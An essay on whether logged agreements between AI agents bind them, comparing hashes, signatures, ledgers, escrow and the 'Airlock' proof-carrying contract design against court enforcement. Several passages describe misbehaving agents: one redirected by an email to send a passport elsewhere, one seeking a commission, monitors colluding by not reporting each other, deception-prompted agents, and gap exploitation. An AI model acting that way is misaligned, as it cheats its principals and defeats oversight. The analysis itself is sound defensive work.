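# Recorded Agreements Between AI Agents as Credible Commitments

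## Commitment, records and incomplete contracts

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have good reason to expect its maker to carry out, even if breaking it would benefit them at the time. Economists and political scientists have long studied such commitments because much of trade and diplomacy requires one side to act first and rely on the other to follow. The same problem now arises for AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that plan and then act through software tools. An agent can make payments, book services or delegate work for its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and the other party may also be an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between agents run entirely by one organisation, agents that meet on a platform with common rules, and agents that deal with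 strangers on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

Two agents can negotiate terms and log them so that either side can detect a later alteration. People disagree about whether such a recorded agreement is also a credible commitment. Some expect software to carry out the terms whether or not the parties still want to comply. Others see the record mainly as evidence for a court or arbitrator. A more sceptical group doubts that either approach helps much unless the agents are already cooperative or expect to deal with each other again. This doubt arises because, as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, instructions, policies and the terms of a deal are all text, and text cannot make an agent comply. The agent may make a mistake, be redirected by a malicious web page, or serve someone with other interests.

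### The commitment problem

The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does: 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and each gets 1, although both could have had 3. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the game to separate commitment problems from information problems. The players already know everything about the game, so better understanding or communication would not help. If A announces that it intends to cooperate, its payoffs stay the same, and it would still do better by defecting.

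Now suppose that A can make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if B cooperates. If B cooperates, A does too and B gets 3. If B defects, A also defects and B gets 1. B therefore cooperates. The promise must be conditional, because B could defect and collect 5 if A promised to cooperate regardless. It must also be binding, because once B has cooperated, A would rather defect and get 5 than cooperate and get 3. B has no reason to believe the promise unless something prevents A from defecting or imposes a penalty of at least 2 for doing so.

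A commitment device is anything that makes a commitment credible by removing options or penalising breach. Dafoe and colleagues call a device "soft" if it penalises non-compliance and "hard" if it removes an option, as when an invader burns the boats and so cannot retreat. They also distinguish devices by how many parties must consent. A large firm that adopts a technical standard commits itself alone and unconditionally, often just by doing something hard to reverse, whereas a legal contract takes effect only when all its parties agree to it. One-sided promises with conditions are harder to construct, because the promisor has to bind itself to more complicated behaviour, but they can add up to a joint commitment. Dafoe and colleagues cite the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which American states each promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular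 vote, provided that enough other states make the same promise.

A recorded agreement between two agents is normally joint and conditional. For example, the buyer owes the price if the seller delivers. Whether the agreement is a hard commitment, a soft one or no commitment device at all depends on how it is enforced. If a program already holds the buyer's money, the buyer can't withhold payment, whereas a buyer who faces only the prospect of court-ordered damages can still refuse to pay but may owe damages for doing so.

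*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines an actor as committed when going back on a course of action would be impossible or costly, but treats the commitment as credible only when others believe that the actor will follow through. A buyer could therefore be bound and still fail to persuade a seller who cannot see what binds it. A record can show the seller what does. Credible commitments can also serve harmful ends. Hammond and colleagues note that ransomware works better if the attacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's files after payment. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, likewise expects that a greater ability to commit would stabilise agreements but also make threats more effective.

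### A sale of data

Suppose a seller's agent can spend 60 preparing a data set that is worth 100 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else. Preparing it creates a surplus of 40, so both principals can gain. But if the agents do not agree on a price until the data is ready, the seller will already have spent the 60 and will have no other buyer. If the two sides then bargain and split the 100 equally, the seller gets 50 and loses 10. A seller's agent that foresees this will not prepare the data, and the buyer misses out on a gain of 50.

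Economists call this hold-up, which means demanding better terms after the other party has made an investment it cannot recover elsewhere. It can happen even if the buyer is not malicious. An equal split would be fair if the seller had not yet spent the 60, and it still sounds fair afterwards.

A binding price of 75, agreed beforehand, solves the problem. The seller ends up with 15 and the buyer with 25. Any other binding price between 60 and 100 would also leave both sides better off than no deal.

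Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, describe assurances between AI agents as cheap talk, meaning statements that can be made freely and don't bind the speaker. This is partly because an operator can start and terminate agents at will, so an agent may not have the stable reputation that keeps people honest over repeated dealings. They built the problem into a board game in which each agent needs the other's coloured chips to cross the board. In one version, an agent promises to pay for its partner's later moves but can refuse when the time comes.

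### What a record can establish

Suppose the two agents settle on 75 and log the agreement. They have several tools for this, which people tend to mention together although the tools do quite different things.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a sound function, nobody can in practice find two files that share a hash. If both agents keep the hash of the contract and the seller later produces a copy with a price of 95, anyone can hash that copy and see that the result does not match. The hash does not show who wrote the contract or whether anyone accepted it.

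A digital signature fills part of that gap. The signer keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key. Signing combines the private key with the contract (usually with its hash), and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both that key and that exact text. The check proves that someone or something with access to the private key signed, but not that the buyer company had authorised its agent to spend 75 or that no intruder had copied the key. For this reason, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats identity binding, the linking of an agent to a known person or company, as a separate piece of infrastructure.

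A shared ledger is a list of entries that several parties keep copies of. In a blockchain, the best-known kind, each new block of entries includes the hash of the block before it. Altering an old entry would break every later link, and the other parties could detect the change by comparing copies. The ledger therefore establishes that an entry existed by a certain point and in a certain order, and it stops one party from quietly deleting the entry or showing different versions to different people. It does not ensure that the entry is true. If the seller's agent logs "data delivered" when it has delivered nothing, the ledger preserves the false statement.

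A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that holds assets and transfers them when coded conditions hold. The buyer's agent might pay 75 into the program at the start, to be held in escrow, which means that the program keeps the money until it either releases it to the seller on delivery or returns it to the buyer after a deadline. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* considers such software the more promising kind of commitment device for agents in the short term, because the other side can verify the commitment by reading the deployed code and the technology needs no special adaptation for AI. According to the paper, the main limit is the kinds of transaction that a blockchain can carry out. An agreement about a building may depend on the building's physical condition, and a program can act on that only through an oracle, which is a person, data feed or procedure that reports outside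 events to a smart contract.

In a self-executing agreement, software carries out the terms regardless of the parties' later wishes. Smart contracts are one kind. Ciliberto and colleagues propose another, in which a checking program stands between the agent and its tools and allows an action only with a mathematical proof that it respects the contract. In their example, a travel agency's agent collects 300 euros from escrow once it has proved that the hotel nights are booked and the visa granted. They distinguish this from a smart contract because it governs bookings, documents and payments in the outside world, and a blockchain is only one possible way of paying.

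One might want a log to do four separate things: show which terms the parties accepted, show who accepted them, show what happened afterwards, and make someone perform.

| | Terms accepted | Who accepted | What happened afterwards | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hash** | Shows whether a text has changed | No | No | No |
| **Digital signature** | Yes, for the signed text | The holder of the key | No | No |
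| **Shared ledger** | Yes, with order and approximate time | Only through signatures | Only events on the ledger itself | No |
| **Smart contract** | The terms as coded | Only through signatures | Events on the ledger, or what an oracle reports | Only for assets the program controls |

The game that Wyse and colleagues designed shows how easily the last column gets confused with the others. In one of their contract types, a language model writes the agreed terms into a structured file, both players accept it, and the game software then moves chips whenever the terms require it. A player who owes a chip and has none left immediately scores zero for the whole game. The game software binds the players, and without it the file would only be a precise record of what they agreed. When Wyse and colleagues introduce the idea, they explain that an outside authority that enforces promises needs to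 know what the parties promised, and that a contract provides that information. The contract therefore depends on an authority that already exists.

### Incomplete contracts

The sale described so far has one delivery and one price. Most agreements of any length must deal with contingencies, possible future events that affect what the parties should do, and nobody can list them all. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, recalls that until 1983 formal economics dealt only with complete contracts, in which the parties write down everything that can ever happen. Lawyers had long known that real contracts are badly worded, ambiguous and full of gaps. Hart's work with Sanford Grossman, and later with John Moore, started from these gaps. Here, an incomplete contract is one that leaves some future situations unaddressed, or treats situations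 the same way when they call for different actions.

Hart's example is a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long-term supply contract. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can be impure in many ways and the contract does not cover them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it. The mine can then ask a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive for the plant. This is hold-up again, but here there is a valid contract and nobody has broken it. A flawless record of that contract would not help the plant, because it would only confirm that the mine had complied.

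Grossman and Hart concluded that what matters under an incomplete contract is who has the right to decide anything the contract leaves out. They called this the residual control right and identified it with ownership. If the plant buys the mine, it can order the cleaner coal, but the mine's manager then has less reason to think of improvements whose benefits the new owner can claim. For a pair of AI agents, the corresponding question is who decides when the log doesn't cover a situation, and hashing or signing the log has no bearing on that.

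Hart and Moore (1985), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, give two reasons why parties leave contracts incomplete. The relevant state of the world may be too complicated to describe in advance, as it can include exchange rates, the likelihood of a strike and the prospect of a war. Even parties who could describe it fully may not yet know how it will affect their own costs and benefits. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents that can act on complex conditions may reduce the problem of incomplete contracting. An agent could also plausibly draft a thousand clauses in the time a lawyer needs for one.

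Adding clauses does not remove the problem that some facts are observable but not verifiable, meaning that both parties know them but cannot prove them to an outsider who could enforce the contract. In Hart and Moore's model, the buyer and the seller both learn what the good is worth and what it costs to supply, but a court never does. The court can establish whether a trade took place, how much money changed hands, and what certain messages contained. If no trade took place, it cannot tell which side refused. (Rubinstein and Wolinsky, in a later paper on contracts that survive renegotiation, credit Grossman and Hart with first distinguishing observable from verifiable facts.) In the data sale, the buyer's agent may test the data and find it useless for the intended purpose, and the seller's agent may know this too, while a judge or a smart contract can confirm only that a file of the right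 size arrived on time.

Hart and Moore also offer a rare theoretical result about the value of a record. They compare two ways of sending messages after the contract is signed. With ordinary mail, nobody can forge a letter, but the recipient can deny having received it. With something like a telegraph company that keeps copies, a public record makes denial impossible. Under ordinary mail, the parties can do little more than fix one price if they trade and another if they do not. With recorded messages, the contract can require each side to send reports and make the price depend on them. The parties can then share risk as well as they could under a complete contract, though in general they will not both have the right incentive to invest. In theory, then, a tamper-proof log can support contracts that signatures alone cannot, but the model assumes that a court enforces the resulting price.

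One of their results is that a fixed price is enough to produce the right investments if the parties care only about average gains and trade is certain to be worthwhile. This result doesn't cover the data example, because in their model each side's investment improves only its own position, while the seller in the example spends 60 to create value for the buyer. If the contract pays 75 for anything that passes as the data set, the seller does better to skip the preparation, send a worthless file and keep 75 instead of 15. The price of 75 therefore works only if someone can tell good data from bad and make the buyer pay for the good data.

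### The condition for keeping a promise

Suppose that the data is good, the buyer has it, and the 75 is due. By not paying, the buyer gains 75. If the buyer is purely self-interested and weighs risks by their average, it keeps its promise when

*p* × *L* ≥ *G*,

where *G* is the gain from breach, *p* is the chance that someone proves the breach and punishes it, and *L* is the loss that the punishment imposes. With *G* at 75 and *p* at 0.9, the loss must be at least 75 / 0.9, or about 83.3.

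An adjudicator, meaning whoever has the power to settle a dispute about terms or facts, may order a defaulting buyer to pay only the 75 it owed. If the chance of that order is 0.9, the buyer's expected loss from refusing to pay is 0.9 × 75, or 67.5, so it saves 7.5 on average by waiting. Paying on time is the better choice only if the buyer would lose more than about 8.3 on top of the 75 when ordered to pay, through interest, legal costs, a forfeited deposit or lost future business.

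A better record raises *p*. To succeed, the seller must prove the terms and the buyer's acceptance of them, prove that it delivered what it promised, and get somebody to act on the finding. Signatures and a ledger might make the proof of terms and acceptance practically certain. But if the seller can prove proper delivery in only six cases out of ten, *p* cannot exceed 0.6 and the necessary loss rises to 125. Good evidence of delivery would bring the necessary loss down towards 75, but no lower, and it would not create the loss itself. If the buyer has posted no deposit, owns nothing that a court can reach and does not care about future trade, *L* is zero, and so is *p* × *L*, even with a perfect log.

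The loss must also matter to whatever makes the choice. Ciliberto and colleagues observe that the law does not generally recognise an AI agent as a person who must answer for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may be liable. They also observe that a legal duty would not by itself give the agent a reason to care. A principal can tell its agent about the penalty, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* says it is unclear how reliably agents built on language models respond to such threats. The inequality therefore describes what a sensible principal would want its agent to do, which may differ from what the agent does.

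The seller can also lose its 75 in ways the inequality does not cover. If the buyer's agent refuses to buy the finished data for more than 50 and the seller's agent signs an amendment accepting that price, the log contains a valid new price and there is no breach to punish. To guard against this, the parties would have to restrict renegotiation, which is the replacement of agreed terms with new ones before performance is complete.

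Escrow changes the other side of the inequality, *G*. Once a program the buyer does not control holds the 75, the buyer can no longer take the data and keep the money, provided the program can detect delivery. *G* then falls to zero, so no punishment is necessary.

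## The case that self-executing agreements bind AI agents

Supporters of self-executing agreements doubt that punishment can work on AI agents. It works on people and companies because they have something to lose and usually stay where others can find them. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that neither is true of AI agents. Nobody can shame an agent into compliance, imprison it or meaningfully fine it, and on a busy network millions of agents may appear, trade and vanish within seconds. If Xu is right, the loss *L* from breaking a promise is close to zero, and the only reliable way to prevent a breach is to remove the gain *G*.

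Xu would bind agents with a smart contract that contains the terms, holds the money and pays it out according to those terms. Suppose one agent hires another to run a computation. The first agent pays into the contract, and the second submits a cryptographic proof that it ran the computation correctly. The contract checks the proof and releases the payment if it is valid. The agents have to trust the code and the blockchain that runs it, but they don't have to trust each other.

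The argument is stronger when payments are very small. Xu points out that a conventional payment processor charges a minimum of about 30 cents, while an agent might pay a tenth of a cent for a single answer from a model. Nobody would go to court over so little, so automatic settlement may be the only enforcement available for these trades.

*The Agent Economy* is a proposal and reports no trial of the system. Its example is also favourable, because few services besides computation produce a result that a program can verify on its own. The argument is weaker when a known company runs the agent, since a court can order the company to pay even if the agent has disappeared.

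Sun, Stephenson and colleagues had already made a similar argument about cooperative AI in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023). Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can achieve joint gains, and many of its methods assume that agents can credibly commit to running a particular program, often with the help of a trusted central mediator. Sun and colleagues, most of whom worked for blockchain organisations, objected that the mediator might cheat and that regulation is too slow to coordinate automated traders. They proposed blockchains as commitment devices and as a realistic place to test whether AI agents can cooperate, because blockchains had already coordinated programs with millions or even billions of dollars at stake, in the presence of determined attackers.

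The attacks they describe count against Xu's claim that trusting the code and the blockchain is not much to ask. The participant who decides the order of transactions on a blockchain can see a pending trade and insert its own just before or after it, at the trader's expense. Most systems in use in 2023 also relied on detecting and penalising cheating rather than preventing it, an approach that fails when one breach pays far more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues cite a loss of $20 million from incidents of this kind.

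### Programs that can read each other

Game theorists have studied a purer form of binding, in which a player hands its decisions to a program that others can inspect. In a model that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it moves. The two programs are in "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

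This example again uses the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give Tennenholtz's solution as a single rule: cooperate if the other program's source code is identical to this one's, and otherwise defect. The table compares this "matching" program with two simpler ones, listing A's payoff first.

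| | B: matching | B: always cooperate | B: always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: matching** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A: always cooperate** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A: always defect** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B submits the matching program, A gets 3 by submitting it too, 1 by always defecting and 0 by always cooperating. A therefore submits the matching program, and the same reasoning applies to B. Neither player can gain by switching to a program that defects, because the other's program would then defect too. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a player facing a program that always defects can't get more than 1, so readable programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

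The matching program is brittle, because an extra space in the other program's code is enough to make it defect. A sturdier program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof below a fixed length and otherwise defects. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof about the other first. If a short enough proof existed that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, turns this conditional into a proof that both cooperate, and the 2022 result uses a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

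In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked results of this kind in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. The work settled an open question about what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones spread, and every population they tried ended in full cooperation.

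Language models can now take part in such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers replaced the strategies' revealing names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better.

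They also had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play repeated games. Over ten rounds, the agents revised their programs after reading the opponent's previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of agents told to avoid deception and a population told to deceive where it helped were both stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their own score took over. So the ability to read each other's code didn't reliably drive out deception or selfishness.

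### Why a signature reveals less than code

Program equilibrium requires that the program a player shows is the one that makes its moves. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move, the outcomes are the same as in the original game (leaving aside players who choose at random). In the prisoner's dilemma, then, both players defect. Each player's program can respond only to what it is shown, and the opponent's swap doesn't change that.

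Unless something enforces a signed agreement, the seller learns from it what the buyer's agent promised but not whether the agent will pay when the payment is due. An agent that will pay and an agent that will not can both validly sign the same contract.

Programs can cooperate with only partial knowledge of each other's identity. In one set of simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% confident that its opponent was one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. When the available signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. The exact threshold depends on the eight programs chosen and on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, so it is not a reliable estimate for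 real agents.

It is also unclear what would count as the code of an agent built on a language model. The other side would need to see the model's weights, instructions, tools and memory, and would need assurance that the operator will not change them later. Cryptography can in principle prove which model produced an output, but Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that this made a model the size of GPT-2, which was already old and small, 10 to 20 times slower to run. Even with full access, a language model's behavior is much harder to predict than that of a ten-line program. DiGiovanni and Clifton accordingly treat full mutual transparency as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems cannot achieve it.

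One way around the difficulty is to use plain language instead of code. In Glass (2026), *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players submit written strategies for sharing or keeping a sum of money, and a language model reads both documents and decides. Among nine strategies, the one that shared with whoever would share with it scored highest, and the one that always kept everything scored lowest. But no player could publish a generous strategy and then act selfishly, because the language model applied the documents as written. The rules of the game enforced the strategies, as in the chip-trading game of Wyse and colleagues, whereas an agent outside such a game can still ignore its published policy.

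### Proof-carrying contracts

Outsiders can limit the effects of an agent's choices even if they can't see how it will choose. Ciliberto and colleagues do this by running the agent inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which holds the assets and controls every tool. In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent, which the family can't inspect, to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa.

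The two sides first sign a contract written in a formal language. Its clauses are conditions that must hold at all times: spending commitments stay within 2,000 euros including fees, the passport goes only to the designated consulate, and the agent books only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The contract's goal is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. The agency's payment of 300 euros is held in escrow, separate from the travel budget.

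No formula defines a good hotel, so the parties also agree on an expert, meaning a procedure whose result they will accept. Here the expert is a specific AI model and prompt, used to rate hotels from photos and reviews. Because the parties fix both at signing, neither can later switch to a model or prompt that favors its side. The Airlock also records each rating, and asking again with the same evidence returns the same score.

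Before signing, both parties verify remotely that the Airlock is running the agreed software. The contract starts only if the escrow is in place, the clauses already hold and enough time remains before the deadline. Otherwise the Airlock returns what it holds.

From then on the agent plans and acts as usual, except that every request to use a tool must come with a proof. The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. Leaving aside small delays, the statement is:

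*Whenever a state* s *satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent can see, the clauses also hold in every state* s′ *that the action could produce from* s.

The states an action could produce include those that occur while it is still running. The agent must also prove that the tool's description covers the action, because otherwise an action with no described effects would pass automatically. A small program called the checker then verifies each step of the proof. The agent has to find the proof, which can be difficult, but checking it is comparatively easy.

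In the example session, the agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The request fails because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks the expert for one twice and gets a 5 both times. It then turns to the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books the first night for 900 euros. It could now prove that committing another 1,100 euros is safe, but not another 1,200, which would bring the total to 2,100.

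Next the agent reads an email telling it to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. It tries, and the Airlock rejects the request because the address does not belong to the consulate. The agent also requests its payment while the visa is still pending, and that request fails too. Once the consulate has granted the visa and all three nights are booked, the agent can prove that the goal is met, and the Airlock pays the 300 euros without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the escrow. It runs its own checks between the agent's requests, so an idle agent can't keep the money in escrow.

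The Airlock never has to work out that the agent wanted a commission or that the email was a trick.

### What the guarantees assume

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever the agent requests, that the contract settles only if the goal has been met, and that settlement or termination begins by the deadline. The theorems cover every agent, including a malicious one, but they depend on seven assumptions about everything other than the agent. The examples of failure in this table are illustrative.

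| Concerns | Assumption | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker** | It accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| **Tools** | The description of each tool covers everything that can happen while it runs | A booking carries a fee that the description omits |
| **Records** | They remain true of the outside world | A hotel cancels a room that the record lists as held |
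| **Terms** | Meeting them gives the parties what they wanted | The hotel has a high rating but is in the wrong town |
| **Control routine** | It starts the contract in a state that meets the clauses and preserves them between requests | It acts too late and the contract overruns its deadline |
| **Host** | It runs the agreed software exactly as specified | Someone changes the booking amount after the check |
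| **Isolation** | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has another way to contact the hotel |

The main attraction of the design is that none of the seven assumptions depends on the agent's honesty. Several do depend on the honesty or competence of others, such as the hotel and the payment service. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but not that a particular booking site behaves as its description claims. They suggest making someone responsible for each assumption and agreeing in advance what happens if it fails.

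Ciliberto and colleagues have published code, but they have yet to measure how often agents can find the proofs in time or how much the whole process costs. Their paper covers one agent working under one contract.

### Binding the assets without binding the agent

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* is subtitled *Commitments AI Agents Cannot Break*. This is accurate for promises not to do something with a tool that the Airlock controls and for promises to pay money that it holds, but not for a promise to do the work. If the agency's agent does nothing for 30 days, it breaks no clause, and the family gets its 300 euros back but has no holiday.

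Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, under which nothing forbidden happens, from liveness properties, under which something required eventually happens. The theorems concern safety. They also cover the deadline, because one clause forbids the contract from still running after that date. They do not guarantee that the agent finishes the trip or that the payment service completes a transfer the Airlock has ordered.

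In program equilibrium, the submitted program makes every move, so the commitment covers everything the player does in the game. A self-executing agreement covers only the assets and actions the parties have put under the software's control, and the agent keeps its own aims. The agency's agent could still choose a partner hotel rated 7 over one rated 9, because the clauses allow both. Whether this matters depends on how much of what each side could lose is under the software's control.

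### What escrow and deposits secure

In the data sale, the seller spends 60 to prepare data worth 100 to the buyer, and the price is 75. Putting the 75 in escrow removes the buyer's gain from refusing to pay. The buyer also can't hold out for a lower price, as long as delivery triggers the payment automatically and the seller doesn't agree to change the terms.

Escrow alone leaves the buyer exposed to a worthless file. Suppose the program runs a test that catches a worthless file with probability *q* and never rejects good data. The seller also posts a deposit *D*, which it loses if it fails the test. An honest seller earns 75 − 60 = 15. A cheating seller skips the preparation and earns 75 if the file passes but loses *D* if it fails, which on average gives it (1 − *q*) × 75 − *q* × *D*. Honesty pays at least as well when

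*D* ≥ 60 / *q* − 75.

If the test catches 80% of worthless files, no deposit is necessary. At 60% the deposit must be at least 25, and at 30% it must be at least 125, which is more than the data is worth to the buyer. If the test catches nothing, no deposit is large enough.

Tests that wrongly reject good data hurt honest sellers. Suppose the test catches 60% of worthless files but also rejects one good data set in ten. The necessary deposit rises from 25 to 45, and an honest seller's average profit falls from 15 to 3. If the buyer receives the lost deposit, it also gains from a wrong rejection and may try to cause one. Deposits can make up for a mediocre test but not for a bad one. A test of data quality is also an oracle, and is as hard to trust as other oracles.

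Owners also can't use their money while it is in escrow. None of these works measures the cost of that. Suppose that funds cost each party 10% a year, and that the price of 75 and a deposit of 25 stay locked for 30 days. The cost is about 0.8, or 2% of the trade's gain of 40. If the funds stay locked for a year, the cost is 10, a quarter of the gain. A buyer with a thousand such purchases under way needs 75,000 in escrow, whereas a buyer with ordinary trade credit could pay its suppliers later out of its sales. The seller has to fund the 60 for preparation from another source, because the escrow pays out only on delivery.

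Deposits therefore favour parties that already have money. Xu proposes that agents without assets could stake their reputation, a public score based on past work that would fall if they defaulted. But Xu also wants any agent to be able to create an identity by generating a pair of cryptographic keys. An agent that defaults could then start again under a new key, losing only the value of its old score, and a newcomer's score has no value yet.

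The program does not protect against every loss. If the seller had no right to sell the data and the buyer later owes someone 1,000 in damages, a deposit of 25 barely helps, and the program may have returned it long before. The buyer could also breach the contract by reselling copies after the program has paid out and has nothing left to withhold. If the seller is offered more lucrative work before starting, it can abandon the sale and lose only its deposit. A deposit of 25 would then make up for the buyer's lost gain, since the buyer expected to gain 25 from the trade.

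### When the terms are wrong

Perfect enforcement of a badly written contract can be worse than no enforcement. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could satisfy every clause and still deliver a useless trip. An agent trying to maximise its profit will tend to find such gaps, because they let it save effort without breaking a clause. A hotel could also manipulate the expert, the model that rates it, by writing its description to get a high rating.

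Ciliberto and colleagues reply that AI can help with the drafting. A "formalizer" agent would turn the parties' wishes into clauses, explain the clauses in ordinary language, and look for outcomes that satisfy them but nobody would want. If the agent showed the family a flight to one city and a hotel in another, they would notice the missing clause before signing. Templates would save people from rewriting common terms, and the parties could test the expert on borderline and deliberately misleading cases.

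This is a good answer to ordinary drafting mistakes, although nobody has yet tested it for these contracts. It is less convincing for long agreements, because the family can reject only the outcomes that somebody thinks to show it. A self-executing version of the coal contract in Hart's example would have paid the mine for high-ash coal. Code can also contain mistakes. In 2016, an attacker exploited one to drain much of the money from The DAO, a fund run by smart contracts.

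The expert partly solves this problem, because the parties can agree on who will decide something instead of writing a rule for it. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the expert holds a small residual control right. But the travel contract gives the expert authority only over hotel ratings.

### Threats and lost recourse

Commitment power also helps people with bad intentions. A threat often fails because carrying it out would hurt the person who made it, and software can remove the option of backing down. Hammond and colleagues warn that credible commitments can make extortion more effective and sustain harmful coordination. Their ransomware example shows that a promise can serve extortion, just as a threat can.

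Commitment can also turn an ordinary negotiation into a race to commit first. Suppose the buyer in the data sale locks its whole budget in a program that will pay exactly 61 for the data and reject any other offer. The seller can accept a profit of 1 or get nothing, so the buyer takes 39 of the 40 available. If the seller has also bound itself to accept no less than 99, there is no sale and both lose. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which agents learned to propose contracts that gave the proposer almost all the gains from cooperation.

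The theory gives little reason to expect fair results. DiGiovanni and Clifton study devices that let players condition their actions and their disclosure of private information on the devices others use. They prove that any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each player expects at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. These outcomes include efficient and fair ones, but also very lopsided ones. Cooperation between the agents may also harm everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues worry about AI systems that developers assign to monitor one another, which could cooperate by not reporting each other's misconduct. In their simulations, agents that knew more about each other generally colluded more.

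Lost recourse is a problem even when nobody makes a threat. The family in the travel example can't veto an authorised payment. This protects the agency from invented complaints, but it also means the family can't stop the payment over a genuine complaint that the clauses don't cover.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring special approval or disclosure for some kinds of contract and limiting the resources that an Airlock can control. They also suggest deposits, insurance and automatic remedies, such as a refund from reserved funds when payment records do not match. Automatic remedies work only for failures that a program can recognise. The design also allows anyone to host an Airlock, so an extortionist could avoid approval requirements by running its own.

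Automatic payment doesn't by itself end legal claims. If the family knows which company runs the agency's agent, it can still sue after the program transfers the 300 euros. But if the agent is anonymous and short-lived, like those Xu has in mind, there may be nobody to sue, and then the program's decision is final in practice even when it is wrong.

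## The case that records are evidence for courts and arbitrators

People who treat recorded agreements mainly as evidence start from the family's right to sue the travel agency. In their view, the law already binds the person or company behind the agent, so nobody needs to bind the agent itself, and the log is needed only to prove what the two sides agreed to.

Fisher and McCormack (2026) make this argument at length in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*. Fisher runs Integra Ledger, a blockchain company, and McCormack was then chief executive of the American Arbitration Association, which administers cases in which the parties let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. They argue that an agent has no legal existence of its own, so what matters is whose authority it carries and how far that authority extends. In a similar analysis, reported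 in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), the law firm Gamma Law says liability must fall on a user, developer, platform operator or other legal person. Fisher and McCormack would aim punishment at principals, whereas Xu gives up on punishment because agents have nothing to lose.

They also deny that a program can replace a contract, because contract law depends on standards that somebody has to interpret, such as good faith and reasonableness. Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" in 1994, included arbitrators in his design for this reason. Fisher and McCormack think that people who later said "code is law" confused executing a transaction with making an agreement, which can create duties long after the money has moved. Both their organisations stand to gain if agents' disputes go to arbitration, but the legal point does not depend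 on that.

### The Legal Context Protocol

The American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026 as an open standard, with Google, IBM and the payments company Circle among its founding contributors. In the launch statement, *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the association concedes that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". Its purpose is to make the agreement provable. When people do business, they leave messages, drafts and signed copies, and somebody remembers what they meant, but two agents that close a deal in seconds may leave only a payment record.

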